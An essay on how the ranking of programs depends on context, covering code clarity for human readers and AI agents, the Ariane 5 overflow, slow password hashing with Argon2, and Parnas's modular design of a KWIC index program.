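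The calculation assumes that a thousand delays of a tenth of a second are as bad as one delay of 100 seconds. This is doubtful for very short delays, since nobody notices 10 microseconds. Happy Coding's *The Subjective Side of Code* points out that an animation drawn 60 times a second gains nothing from code that runs faster than that. At that rate each frame lasts 16.7 milliseconds, enough for the virtual functions to handle about 1.5 million shapes and the table about 15 million, ignoring all other work. A viewer therefore sees no difference between the two versions below 1.5 million shapes, while between 1.5 and 15 million only the table finishes within the frame.

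The person who chooses the program may not be the one who pays the programmers, buys the machines or waits for the results. A company that runs software on its own servers pays for both the programmers and the machines. A company that sells desktop software pays the programmers, while its customers buy the machines and wait. If that company counts only its own expenses, it has no reason to accept even one extra hour of reading code in exchange for speed until customers complain or leave. Most of the programs on Muratori's list run on their users' machines, whereas Martin was thinking of organisations that can add processors themselves. Part of their disagreement disappears once each names the people he has in mind, but somebody still has to decide how much a second of a customer's time counts against a second of a programmer's.

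### Whether clarity belongs to the code or its reader

The figure of two reading hours assumed a typical reader. Muratori and Martin have both programmed for decades, yet they disagreed about how easy the same one-line formula was to follow.

Happy Coding gives a smaller example: two programs that draw practically the same animation of a falling ball. The first moves the ball down two pixels in each frame and returns it to the top when it leaves the window. The second sets a duration of 150 frames and calculates the ball's position from the current frame number. The tutorial suggests that the first will seem clearer to people who think about what changes between frames, and the second to people who think about the whole movement, though this is a teacher's guess and wasn't measured. Which program is better also depends on the planned changes. If the window becomes taller but the fall has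 to last the same time, the second program needs no new timing. If the ball has to speed up as it falls, the first is probably easier to adapt.

A third program in the tutorial moves the ball vertically in one style and horizontally in the other. It works, but readers have to follow both ways of thinking. Most would probably find it harder to read than either of the other two, which suggests that some differences in clarity don't depend much on the reader.

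Researchers have tried to measure clarity from the code alone. In *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (2017), Simone Scalabrino and colleagues compared many code metrics, including measures of complexity and readability, with how well programmers understood pieces of code. They reported that none of the metrics captured understanding. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to calculate a clarity score, but it does not prove that clarity depends only on the reader, because the metrics may have missed what makes code clear.

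*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) studied people who had produced JavaScript with AI coding agents and found that those whose code had fewer lines and a smaller proportion of comments understood it better. This does not show that deleting comments helps, because the study did not vary the code while holding everything else fixed, and a shorter program contains less to understand. Some readers want more comments. *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering* (2026) describes four users judging one piece of code. After changes that satisfied three of them, the fourth still wanted a formal description at the top of the function. A single clarity score would be wrong for at least one of these users, though the case is only an illustration.

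### AI agents as readers

AI agents now also read and change code. If clarity depended entirely on the individual reader, a score designed around human readers should not predict how well a language model handles the same code. Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, using 5,000 Python solutions to programming-contest problems. They asked models to reorganise each program without changing what it did, then ran its tests to see whether the model had broken it.

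Borg and colleagues found that five medium-sized models broke fewer programs when the original code scored well on CodeHealth, a commercial measure meant to reflect how hard code is for people to understand. The difference was 9 to 15 percentage points. Qwen3-Coder, the most reliable of the five, broke 19 per cent of the higher-scoring programs and 28 per cent of the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, broke 13 and 16 per cent, and the coding agent Claude Code broke 4 and 5 per cent. Neither of the last two differences was statistically significant, but Sonnet and Claude Code were tested on only 1,000 programs.

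People and models therefore seem to have trouble with some of the same code, although the score was poor at predicting which individual programs would break. Some of the extra failures may have come from larger edits rather than misunderstanding, because messy code gives a model more to change. The models also improved the score more often when they started from low-scoring programs. Several of the researchers work for CodeScene, which sells the score.

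Borg and colleagues also measured *perplexity*, which shows how hard it is for a model to predict the next piece of code, and found no practically meaningful relationship between it and the human-oriented score. This seems to conflict with earlier work by Abdelsalam and colleagues, who compared perplexity with recordings of programmers' brain activity and concluded that people and models have difficulty with similar code. Borg and colleagues suggest that averaging perplexity over a whole file may hide a few confusing lines.

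Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, tested an agent on larger projects. They made a tidy and a messy version of each of six code repositories, keeping the behaviour the same, and wrote 33 tasks. Claude Code attempted each task ten times on each version, 660 attempts in all. It passed 91.3 per cent of the hidden tests on tidy code and 92.1 per cent on messy code, which is practically no difference. On tidy code it read 7 per cent fewer *tokens* (the small pieces of text that a model processes) and returned 34 per cent less often to files it had already edited.

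The results varied widely around the averages. Excluding six control tasks, the agent read less of the tidy code on 16 tasks and more on 11. One of the largest reductions came in a project where two functions each contained a switch statement several hundred lines long. After a clean-up moved the cases into small, named functions, the agent could search for the right place to edit, and it read 35 per cent fewer tokens. This supports Martin's preference for small functions. But in another project the clean-up added small functions around the main logic without simplifying it, and the agent read 8 per cent more. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource and used its analysis tool to define tidy code, so reporting no gain in the pass rate adds to their credibility.

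Of the things that make code clear, good names are the most likely to work for most readers. Muratori and Martin both prefer descriptive names, and Borg and colleagues cite research in which developers found defects faster when variables had suitable ones. Names also matter for language models. Trivedi and Schmitt describe an experiment by Le and colleagues in which replacing informative names with uninformative ones cut GPT-4o's accuracy at summarising code from 87.3 to 58.7 per cent. In a compiled language such as C++, a longer variable name does not normally slow the program down, so programmers can make names clearer without losing speed. But the conflict Muratori measured is about how code is structured, so evidence about names does not settle it.

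If agents did all the reading, the break-even point would move again. Trivedi and Schmitt cite an average of about 4 million tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified. Suppose the lookup table made an agent read 7 per cent more on each change. At $3 per million tokens, each change would cost an extra 84 cents, and 20 changes a year would cost an extra $16.80 instead of $200. The table would then pay for itself at about 3 × 10¹¹ calls a day, a twelfth of the earlier figure. But *Back to the Future* (2026) predicts that legal requirements will keep people auditing software for the foreseeable future. Where people still have to read the code, the calculation must include at least some of their time at $100 an hour.

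## Deployment environment: rocket guidance code and password hashing

A program's context includes its deployment environment as well as its readers and users. This environment includes the machine that runs the program, the data it receives and the people who attack it. In 1996, guidance software that had been reliable caused the loss of a rocket after its environment changed. For password storage, engineers deliberately choose a slow program that needs a lot of memory, although they would normally want a fast one that needs little.

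### The overflow on Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 37 seconds after main-engine ignition began, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the report of the independent Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, traces the loss to a single number too large for the format in which the guidance software tried to store it.

The number came from the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement and sends the results to the main computer. The computer steers by swivelling the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two of these systems with identical hardware and software, so that one could take over if the other failed. Their software was practically the same as on the earlier Ariane 4.

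Before launch, part of this software aligns the unit by working out which way is down and which way is north. To check the precision of the alignment, it calculates a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on the horizontal velocity the unit senses. The failure on 4 June happened in six steps.

1. The alignment function kept running after lift-off, although its results mean nothing once the rocket is moving.
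2. The horizontal bias grew with the rocket's horizontal velocity. The program held it as a 64-bit floating-point number, a format with room for very large values, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767.
3. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the value became too large for the integer. The program had no protection for this conversion, so the processor raised an error.
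4. The specification required a unit to report any such error, store the details and shut down its processor. The backup unit shut down first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason.
5. The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data. It swivelled the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
6. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. The force of the air tore off the boosters, which triggered the self-destruct system.

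The alignment function would have stopped by itself about ten seconds after the error. It ran that long because of an Ariane 4 requirement. If a countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the crew could restart it without repeating the normal alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the project kept it so that both rockets would have the same software.

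### Why the conversion had no protection

The engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that could cause one during a conversion. They protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because protection takes processor time, and the project had limited the load on the unit's computer to 80 per cent. They reasoned that these three either had physical limits or would stay far below the largest value that fitted.

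The Inquiry Board found that the horizontal bias could not reach the limit during the first 40 seconds of an Ariane 4 flight, even allowing for an adequate margin. But Ariane 5 accelerated harder at the start and followed a different path, and its horizontal velocity built up five times as fast.

Suppose the horizontal bias is proportional to horizontal velocity and peaks at a hypothetical 8,000 on Ariane 4, about a quarter of the limit. On a rocket with five times the horizontal velocity, it would peak at 40,000, which exceeds the limit. Any peak above a fifth of the limit on Ariane 4 would therefore have caused an overflow on Ariane 5.

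The real program can be ranked against a hypothetical version that also protects the last three variables, replacing any value that is too large with the largest one that fits. On Ariane 4, neither version fails and the real program uses less processor time, so it is better. On Ariane 5, the same code fails and the rocket is lost. Nothing in flight depended on the value that overflowed, so the protected version would have kept working and is the better program for that rocket.

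The two advantages are very unequal, since three extra checks might have taken very little processor time, whereas their absence led to the loss of a launcher. A third version, which switched off the alignment function immediately after lift-off, would also have been safe on both rockets. The Inquiry Board recommended this change and doubted that the function should ever have run in flight, even on rockets that needed the late restart. The accident therefore shows that the ranking of two programs reversed when the environment changed, but it doesn't show that engineers had to choose between a program good for Ariane 4 and one good for Ariane 5.

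### Separating context from testing and reuse

Ariane 5 is often used as a lesson about testing, and the Inquiry Board found much to criticise in how the unit was tested. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The supplier tested the unit under environmental conditions harsher than Ariane 5 required, but nobody tested it with the new rocket's countdown and flight path. Simulations of complete flights used specially written software in place of the real units.

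The project had planned to include the real units in those simulations but dropped the plan in 1992, on the grounds that the units were already fully qualified, the test signals would be too imprecise, real equipment could not simulate failures, and the simulator ran on a slower cycle than the units. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but saw a definite risk in relying on earlier use on Ariane 4. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software in a simulation with the actual flight data, and it failed in the same way, so a similar test before the launch could have saved the rocket.

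Such a test would have shown the engineers that a program they trusted on one rocket was unsuitable for Ariane 5, in time for them to change it. It would not have made the existing code any better, because the problem came from the difference in trajectory and poor testing only left it unnoticed. The engineers reused the program in a new environment and trusted it because of its reputation in the old one.

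A critic could argue that the program was already bad on Ariane 4, and one of its faults, the rule of shutting down after an error, did exist on both rockets. Shutting down makes sense if a component has broken at random, because the backup probably still works, but a design error affects both units at once. The board wanted engineers to assume that software is faulty until they have shown otherwise. By that standard the shutdown rule was poor design on Ariane 4 too, even though this overflow could not trigger it there. The case for context therefore rests only on the unprotected conversion, which was harmless on Ariane 4's trajectory but led to the loss of Ariane 5.

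The board also proposed that makers of critical equipment be required to state the limits that follow from how they built it. A declared maximum for the horizontal bias would have given engineers a limit to check the new trajectory against. A general rating of the software's quality would not have helped them, because the software was already rated well.

### Why stored passwords need a slow hash

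On Ariane, less processor time was always preferable if nothing else changed. With password hashing, even that is no longer true.

A *hash function* turns an input of any length into a string of fixed length, called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the input. One use is to check that a file has not changed. A publisher announces the file's hash, and anyone who downloads the file can hash it and compare the two hashes. A faster function is better for this job. The documentation for BLAKE3, a modern hash function, advertises its speed first and describes a file-checking tool about ten times faster than a common alternative.

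The same documentation warns programmers not to use BLAKE3 for passwords, "because it's designed to be fast, whereas password hashing should not be fast", and recommends a function called Argon2 instead.

A website stores hashes instead of passwords so that a thief who copies its files does not get the passwords. At each login, it hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief can do the same with guesses, on their own machines and without the website's limit on failed attempts. The website calculates one hash per login, while the thief may need billions to find one password. Making each hash take half a second therefore delays the user only slightly but seriously slows the thief's search.

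Websites also add a random string, called a *salt*, to each password before hashing it. This forces a thief to attack each account separately and makes hashes calculated in advance useless. But *Evaluating Argon2 Adoption and Effectiveness in Real-World Software* (Tippe and Berner, 2025) points out that a salt does not fix the weakness of a fast hash, because each guess still takes little computation.

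A random eight-character password drawn from a set of 95 symbols has 95⁸, or about 6.6 × 10¹⁵, possible values. Dividing that number by the number of guesses per second gives the time needed to try them all.

| Secret | At 10¹⁰ guesses a second | At 10⁴ guesses a second |
|---|---|---|
| Eight random characters | 8 days | 21,000 years |
| The same, with 1,000 times the hardware | 11 minutes | 21 years |
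| A typical password from a 2009 leak | less than a millisecond | 6 minutes |
| A random 112-bit secret | 10¹⁶ years | 10²² years |

These are the longest times needed to guess the random secrets, and on average a thief needs half as long. Both rates are realistic for one graphics card. Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* reports 2.8 × 10¹⁰ guesses a second against the fast hash SHA-256 on an RTX 5090, a gaming card. In *RTX 5090 Bcrypt speeds*, posted on a forum for password-cracking software, maxdha (2025) reported about 9,900 guesses a second on the same model against bcrypt, an older slow hash, with 1,024 rounds.

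The third row of the table shows the limits of a slow hash. Tippe and Berner took 16 million passwords of at least eight characters from the 2009 leak of the website RockYou and estimated how many guesses each would withstand. The median was only about 3.4 million, because people choose predictable words and patterns. A hash slow enough to protect such a password for long would make the delay at login intolerable.

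The last row shows why a fast hash is harmless in other settings. A secret with 112 random bits has about 5 × 10³³ possibilities, too many to try at any speed. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards institute, require a password hashing scheme for the lists of one-time codes that websites issue to users if the codes are shorter than 112 bits, but accept an ordinary approved hash for longer ones. File checking is safer still, because a forger would have to try about 10⁷⁷ files to find a different one with the same 256-bit hash. A slow hash adds nothing useful there, and at half a second each, a million small files would take nearly six days to check.

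### How Argon2 works

Argon2 won an open competition for password hashing functions in 2015. *Argon2 Memory-Hard Function for Password Hashing and Proof-of-Work Applications* (RFC 9106), by Biryukov, Dinu and colleagues, describes it for programmers. Whoever installs it chooses the amount of memory, the number of passes over that memory and the number of *lanes*, which are rows of memory that separate processor cores can fill at the same time.

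1. It mixes the password, the salt and the settings into a starting value of 64 bytes.
2. It divides the memory into blocks of 1,024 bytes, arranged in lanes, and fills the first two blocks of each lane from the starting value.
3. It fills each later block by combining the previous block in the lane with another, earlier block.
4. If the settings call for more passes, it goes through the memory again and mixes new values into the old ones.
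5. It combines the last blocks of all the lanes and hashes the result to produce the output.

Two gibibytes (GiB) of memory hold about two million blocks. For most of the process, the contents of the previous block determine which earlier block comes next, so an attacker cannot know in advance which blocks will be needed. An attacker who discards blocks to save memory has to recalculate them. The best shortcut that Biryukov and colleagues report for one pass reduces the product of the attacker's computing time and chip area by a factor of about 2.1.

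Choosing blocks this way makes the order of memory reads depend on the password, so an attacker on the same machine might learn something from the timing. The recommended version, Argon2id, therefore keeps the order independent of the password for the first half of the first pass.

A graphics card's thousands of small processors share one memory, so the memory each guess needs limits how many guesses the card can work on at once. *Qatsi* (2025), a proposal for generating passwords from a master secret, calculates that a card with 40 gigabytes can work on at most 312 guesses at once if each needs 128 mebibytes (MiB). If each needs 2 GiB, the same calculation gives a limit of 19.

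The speed at which a graphics card can move data also limits how fast it can guess passwords. *Minimum Password Settings*, a page of recommendations for programmers, uses this limit to keep an attacker with one good card below 10,000 guesses a second. Its formula implies that a guess requiring one pass over 46 MiB moves about twice that amount, or 96 million bytes. A card that can move 960 billion bytes a second can therefore make at most about 10,000 guesses a second, however quickly it calculates.

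### Which settings to use

The website has to supply the memory too. A server with 64 GiB can check 32 passwords at once if each takes 2 GiB, or about 1,400 if each takes 46 MiB, ignoring its other work. Boot.dev, a programming course, warns that a resource-intensive setting can let a burst of login attempts cause a denial of service. It gives the minimum recommended by OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. *Best practices for SASL password hashing and storage* (Whited, 2026), a draft standard for logging in to internet services, sets a much higher minimum.

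| Argon2id setting | Memory | Passes | Lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biryukov and colleagues, first choice | 2 GiB | 1 | 4 |
| Biryukov and colleagues, if memory is short | 64 MiB | 3 | 4 |
| Whited, minimum (draft) | 2 GiB | 2 | 1 |
| OWASP, minimum | 19 MiB | 2 | 1 |

Biryukov and colleagues present their first choice as a default for all environments, which is about as close as this field comes to a context-free recommendation. But they add a second choice for machines with less memory, and they adjust the settings for particular uses. They suggest half a second and 1 GiB of memory on two processor cores for a public-facing login server, and three seconds and 6 GiB for unlocking an encrypted hard drive, where the user waits only once.

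NIST's guidelines recommend setting the cost factor of a password hash "as high as practical without negatively impacting verifier performance", rather than at a fixed number, and increasing it as computers become faster. Whited suggests that hashing take about a quarter of a second for an ordinary login and much less for tokens that a server has to check many times a second. A suitable setting can become too low within a few years, even if the program and the website stay the same, because attackers can buy faster graphics cards.

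Many programmers seem to accept their tools' default settings. Tippe and Berner examined 161 open-source projects that use Argon2 and found that 75 had settings weaker than OWASP recommends. The most common setting used only 4 MiB of memory, which they attribute to the defaults in software libraries. Password managers and encryption tools did not have stronger settings than other applications, although the sample included only 15 of them.

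### Dominance when a direction reverses

Of the four invented programs at the start, C and D were the only pair whose ranking held in every context. C was better because it was both faster and clearer. That conclusion assumed everybody preferred more speed. One program dominates another only if it is at least as good on every attribute, and nobody can check that without knowing whether more or less of each attribute is better.

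BLAKE3 is faster than Argon2 and uses less memory, so it is better on both counts for checking files. The same measurements make Argon2 better on both counts for storing passwords, where slower hashing and higher memory use are preferable, at least up to the limit of what the server can handle.

This reversal severely limits any partial ranking that holds in every context. If s(p) is the speed of program p, then for p to be at least as good as q in both contexts, file checking requires s(p) ≥ s(q) and password storage requires s(p) ≤ s(q), so the speeds must be equal. The same is true of any attribute that is desirable in one context and undesirable in another: no program can dominate another in both unless they tie exactly on that attribute. With a trade-off, dominance still rules out programs that are worse on everything, but a reversal can make those programs the best.

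Describing the attributes differently can avoid the reversal. A website's operator wants each login to use few of the site's resources and each guess to use many of an attacker's. *Minimum Password Settings* rates PBKDF2, another slow hash, as the worst choice because it runs slowly on the website's processor but quickly on the attacker's graphics card. Biryukov and colleagues also look for the settings that demand the most resources from an attacker for a fixed amount of the website's time. If the two attributes are the website's resource use and the attacker's, lowering the first or raising the second is always an improvement, and BLAKE3 and Argon2 become incomparable.

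This describes what websites want more accurately, but it still does not give a ranking that holds in every context. Choosing the second attribute required knowing about the attacker, and that attribute does not help a person checking downloads. Despite PBKDF2's low rating, Whited recommends it where a system must comply with a US government standard for cryptography, and otherwise prefers Argon2 for new systems.

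### Different contexts or different specifications

Someone could object that none of these programs were competing, because checking files and storing passwords are different jobs, and so are guiding Ariane 4 and guiding Ariane 5. A complete specification would have named the job and made the ranking clear. On this view, the examples show only that a program should meet its specification, which nobody denies.

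The objection is partly right about hashing. BLAKE3 and Argon2 serve different purposes, and a reversal is more convincing if the task stays the same. Argon2 alone provides such a case, because it can be set to use 2 GiB or 46 MiB of memory to check a password. On a laptop that unlocks its drive once a day, the larger setting is better because it resists guessing and the owner barely notices the delay. On a login server with 64 GiB of memory and hundreds of people logging in at once, that setting could stop the service, so the smaller one is better.

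On Ariane, too, the task was to measure a rocket's orientation and movement. One can call it two tasks by writing each rocket's trajectory into the specification, as the Inquiry Board recommended. But if a ranking becomes definite only once the specification includes the environment, then the ranking depends on the environment, which is the point in dispute. The objector has replaced a score f(p) for each program with a score f(p, c) for each program in a context c. The context part of the claim denies only that f(p) can be right in every context.

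Complete specifications are also hard to write in advance, because which facts about an environment matter depends on the program. Horizontal velocity after lift-off mattered to the alignment function only because the function was still running and stored a result in 16 bits. To see that the specification needed this fact, someone would have had to know both the limits of the code and the new trajectory, but different people knew each.

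Even a complete specification can leave a trade-off. Tippe and Berner simulated a thief who spends $1 on each account, using costs from cryptocurrency mining and an artificial set of passwords twice as strong, in bits, as those from RockYou. The thief cracked 88 per cent of the passwords under SHA-256, 51 per cent under Argon2 with 46 MiB and 39 per cent under Argon2 with 2 GiB. A website operator whose server can run either Argon2 setting still has to decide whether protecting another 12 accounts in 100 is worth using about 45 times as much memory for every login.

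## Future changes: two designs for the same index program

A website operator can strengthen a password hash by changing one setting. Most changes to a program require rewriting code, and how much depends on how the original programmers divided it up. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) compared two ways of dividing a small program. The two versions could run identically, but he argued that one would be much easier to change.

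### What the program does

The program produces a KWIC index (short for "key word in context"), which lets readers find a title by any word in it. It reads a list of lines and forms every *circular shift* of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end. It then prints all the shifts in alphabetical order. Suppose the input has two lines:

1. cheap software
2. software costs money

The first line has two shifts and the second has three, so the index has five entries. A reader looking for "software" finds both titles next to each other at the end.

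| Entry in the index | Original line | Starts at character | Shift number |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheap software | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| costs money software | 2 | 25 | 4 |
| money software costs | 2 | 31 | 5 |
| software cheap | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| software costs money | 2 | 16 | 3 |

The third column gives positions in the stored text, which has one marker after each word. The last column numbers the shifts in their order before sorting.

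### Two ways to divide the program

Parnas treated a module as a piece of work for one person or group. His *step-based design* has a module for each processing stage.

1. Input reads the lines and stores their characters in memory, four to a memory cell. It also records where each line starts.
2. Circular Shift builds a table with a pair of numbers for each shift: its original line and the position of its first character. For the example, the pairs are (1, 1), (1, 7), (2, 16), (2, 25) and (2, 31).
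3. Alphabetizer builds a second table with the same pairs in alphabetical order.
4. Output uses the sorted table and the stored characters to print the index.
5. Master Control runs the other modules in order.

Based on small experiments, Parnas thought most programmers would divide the task roughly this way. The people writing the modules must first agree on the exact layout of the tables, because several modules use them directly.

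In the *information-hiding design*, each module contains a decision that the code in other modules does not rely on.

1. Line Storage holds the lines. Other modules reach them only through functions such as CHAR(2, 2, 1), which returns the first character of the second word of line 2, the "c" of "costs".
2. Input reads the lines and passes them to Line Storage.
3. Circular Shifter has similar functions for shifts. CSCHAR(4, 1, 1) returns the first character of the first word of shift 4, which is the same "c".
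4. Alphabetizer has one function that prepares the ordering and another, ITH, that looks up a position in it. ITH(2) returns 4, because shift 4 comes second in the index.
5. Output prints the shifts in alphabetical order.
6. Master Control again runs the other modules.

To print the second entry, Output calls ITH(2) and then uses CSCHAR to fetch the characters of shift 4. The code in Output is the same whether Circular Shifter stores a full copy of every shift, stores only an index, or works out each character on request.

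### Five likely changes

Parnas listed five decisions he thought likely to change and worked out which modules a programmer would have to edit for each. The table follows his analysis, with details from Aldrich's *Design Analysis*, a set of university course slides.

| Change | Step-based design | Information-hiding design |
|---|---|---|
| Use a different input format | Input | Input |
| Stop keeping all lines in memory | All five modules | Line Storage |
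| Stop packing four characters to a cell | All five modules | Line Storage |
| Store whole shifts instead of an index | Circular Shift, Alphabetizer, Output | Circular Shifter |
| Spread the sorting over the time it takes to produce the index | Alphabetizer, Output, perhaps Master Control | Alphabetizer |

The five changes take 16 or 17 module edits in the step-based design and five in the information-hiding design. If each change is a separate attribute, the information-hiding design dominates, since it needs fewer edits for four changes and the same number for the other.

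But the result depends on which changes are on the list, and Parnas called his list partial. Suppose a client wants each entry to show the page number of the original title. The step-based design needs changes in only two modules. Input can store the page numbers in a new table, and Output can look them up because every pair already includes the line number. The information-hiding design probably needs changes in four. Input has to read the page numbers, Line Storage needs a function that returns them, and Output has to print them. Circular Shifter probably needs a new function too, because Output has no direct way to find the original line.

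The number of edited modules is a rough measure of effort, since one difficult edit can take longer than four easy ones. The page-number example also weakens Parnas's argument less than it seems to. He later decided that Circular Shifter should have had a function for finding the original line, which would reduce the four edits to three.

Parnas's evidence was his analysis and the successful use of the second design in undergraduate class projects; he did not time anybody making these changes. He also thought the second design easier to understand one module at a time, but called this his "subjective judgment". McConnell (2017) cites later support from the software engineer Barry Boehm, who reported in 1987 that information hiding was a powerful way to avoid rework, especially as software evolved. Frederick Brooks had criticised the idea in his book *The Mythical Man-Month*, but wrote in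 the anniversary edition that "Parnas was right, and I was wrong".

### Why the storage might change

Two of Parnas's five changes affect how the program stores its lines. The example's 36 characters, including markers, fill nine memory cells when packed four to a cell and 36 when stored one to a cell. Packing saves memory but slows the program. In *Software Design Spaces*, Cai and Sullivan (2004) turned Parnas's remarks into rules for when each method makes sense.

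| Size of input | Small memory | Large memory |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Packed | Packed or unpacked |
| Medium | Packed | Packed |
| Large | Disk | Disk |

A library whose computer has a large memory might start with unpacked characters, pack them as its catalogue grows, and later move them to disk. Each change requires edits to all five modules in the step-based design, but only to Line Storage in the information-hiding design. Someone who indexes one finished book and then discards the program never needs either change.

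Cai and Sullivan also found that Parnas's description, taken literally, allowed two choices that fit badly together. With a small input and a small memory, a programmer could pack the original characters to save memory and then store a full copy of every shift. Parnas's modules would make either choice easy to change later, but somebody would still have to notice the conflict.

### The possible cost in speed

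Parnas warned that the information-hiding design could be much less efficient if programmers implemented it carelessly. The five entries in the example contain 80 letters. If Circular Shifter holds only an index, printing each letter takes a call to CSCHAR, which calls CHAR, so the letters alone take 160 calls. Sorting takes more. The step-based design moves between modules much less often because its modules work through the tables directly.

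Parnas proposed a tool that would let programmers write separate functions and would then insert each function's code directly where other modules used it. Compilers now do this for many functions, and Aldrich uses the example to argue that better compilers make better designs practical. Muratori's virtual functions are harder to insert this way.

With a suitable tool, both designs could produce the same running program. Their speed, memory use and test results would then be identical, and only someone reading or changing the source code would notice a difference. A benchmark that measured those three things would give both designs the same score, even if the client expected to change the storage every year.

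### Drawing a map of the dependencies

Counting edited modules becomes difficult in a large program, where one change can lead to others. A *design structure matrix* records these connections in a square table whose rows and columns list the same design decisions. A mark means that the row's decision depends on the column's. Cai and Sullivan give a small example with two parts, A and B.

| | A's data structure | B's algorithm | B's data structure |
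|---|---|---|---|
| A's data structure | – | | |
| B's algorithm | × | – | × |
| B's data structure | | × | – |

B's algorithm and data structure depend on each other, so one person or group should choose them together. B's algorithm also depends on A's data structure, so a programmer who changes A may have to rewrite B. If the designers agree on an interface between the two parts, A's data structure and B's algorithm both depend on the interface instead. Either can then change without affecting the other, as long as the interface stays the same.

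*The Structure and Value of Modularity in Software Design* (Sullivan, Griswold and colleagues, 2001) applied these matrices to both KWIC designs and extended the method to include conditions outside the designer's control. Aldrich's version adds a row and column for each of Parnas's five changes. The changes affect data formats shared by several modules in the step-based design, but only the code behind the interfaces in the information-hiding design.

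### Putting a value on being able to change

Sullivan and colleagues thought that the usual emphasis on making software easy to change was only loosely connected to creating value in a particular context. A design that makes a change easy is worth little extra if nobody will want that change, so they used methods from finance to value the two designs.

A financial *option* gives its owner the right to make a trade later, with no obligation to do so. A replaceable module gives a similar right, because a team can try a new version and keep the old one if the new one is worse. Baldwin and Clark (2002), in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, explain how to value this right. In their model, the *net option value* of module i is

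NOV_i = max over k of [σ_i · √n_i · Q(k) − C_i(n_i) · k − Z_i]

where:

- k is the number of new versions that the team tries, chosen to make the result as large as possible;
- σ_i is the module's *technical potential*, or how widely the value of new versions is likely to vary;
- n_i is the module's complexity, such as the number of design decisions in it;
- Q(k) is the average gain from the best of k versions, in standard deviations, counting the gain as zero if they are all worse than the old one;
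- C_i(n_i) is the cost of trying one version;
- Z_i is the cost of the module's *visibility*, meaning the rework that a new version causes in other modules.

In the model, the values of new versions follow a normal distribution centred on the value of the old one, so Q(1) is about 0.40, Q(2) about 0.68 and Q(3) about 0.89. Each extra attempt adds less than the one before, so eventually another attempt costs more than its expected gain.

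Take a module for which σ_i · √n_i is $1 million and each attempt costs $250,000. If no other module needs rework, one attempt is worth about $150,000 after costs, two about $180,000 and three about $140,000, so the team should try two versions. If a new version would also cause $200,000 of rework elsewhere, even two attempts would lose money, so the team should leave the module alone and its option value is zero. The model uses this rework cost to represent the advantage of hiding a decision. When Parnas's programmers change the storage format, the rework in other modules is large in the step-based design but close to zero in the information-hiding design.

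Dividing a program into independent modules also lets a team keep its successes and discard its failures. Suppose that new versions of two modules each have an even chance of being $1 million better or $1 million worse than the old ones. A team that can adopt them separately gains an average of $500,000 from each, or $1 million in total. If the modules are so closely connected that the team must adopt both or neither, it gains only when both are better. That happens a quarter of the time and brings $2 million, so the average gain is $500,000.

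Baldwin and Clark value a whole design by adding up the values of its modules and subtracting the cost of creating the modular structure. Sullivan and colleagues found that the option values of the two KWIC designs agreed with Parnas's conclusions. This is only modest support, because the calculation expresses Parnas's reasoning in monetary terms but does not test it against the cost of real changes. It also needs an estimate of each module's technical potential, σ_i. A manager who expects no useful new versions can set every σ_i to zero, which leaves the information-hiding design with no option value to justify any extra cost.

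The calculation gives each design a single score, but that score depends on a forecast of future changes. It applies to the program only in that context, and a different forecast can reverse the ranking.

Users of the method also found errors in it later. In *A Value-Oriented Theory of Modularity in Design*, Cai and Sullivan described software that derives the matrices from a logical model of a design. The software revealed oversights in the matrices that Sullivan's group had drawn by hand. Cai and Sullivan also found that Baldwin and Clark's model left out indirect effects, where a change to one module forces a change to a second, which forces a change to a third. Leaving these out probably makes designs with many dependencies, such as the step-based one, look better than they are.

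### How likely the change has to be

Whether the information-hiding design saves time depends on how likely the storage format is to change. Suppose the design takes 3 extra days to build and saves 10 days if the format changes later. (These numbers are invented. Parnas expected the design to help separate groups start work sooner, so it might take less time to build on a large project.) If the probability of the change is p, the expected saving is 10p days. The design therefore saves time on average when 10p > 3, or when p is above 0.3.

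The information-hiding design saves 5 days on average for the library with a growing catalogue, where p might be 0.8, but loses 2.5 days for the person indexing one book, where p might be 0.05. The program does the same job with the same code for both clients, so the better design is different only because their expected futures differ.

The 3 extra days also protect against other changes, which lowers the threshold. The storage change affects five modules in one design and one in the other, so the 10 days saved come to 2.5 for each module that programmers don't have to edit. At that rate, Parnas's second and third changes would each save 10 days, his fourth 5 days, and his fifth at least 2.5, for a total of at least 27.5 days. If all four are equally likely, the information-hiding design saves time on average when each has a probability above 3/27.5, or about 0.11.

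Two managers who disagree about p may be able to settle the matter by asking the client about its plans. If they agree that p is 0.3, the two designs require the same amount of work on average, but the managers could still choose differently. One might accept 3 certain days of work to avoid risking a 10-day delay just before a deadline, while the other might take that risk to deliver sooner. Learning more about the client's plans would not determine how much risk they should accept.

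### The case against building for change

Followers of Extreme Programming, a development method from the 1990s, say "You aren't gonna need it" to programmers who want to prepare for changes that may never come. The obvious argument for this slogan is that predictions are often wrong. Aldrich says that information hiding keeps each change within one module only if the designers correctly predict what will change, and he calls this "a big if". Suppose a program has five decisions that might change, and protecting each one separately takes 3 days, or 15 days in total. If only one changes and the protection saves 10 days, the team has lost 5 days overall.

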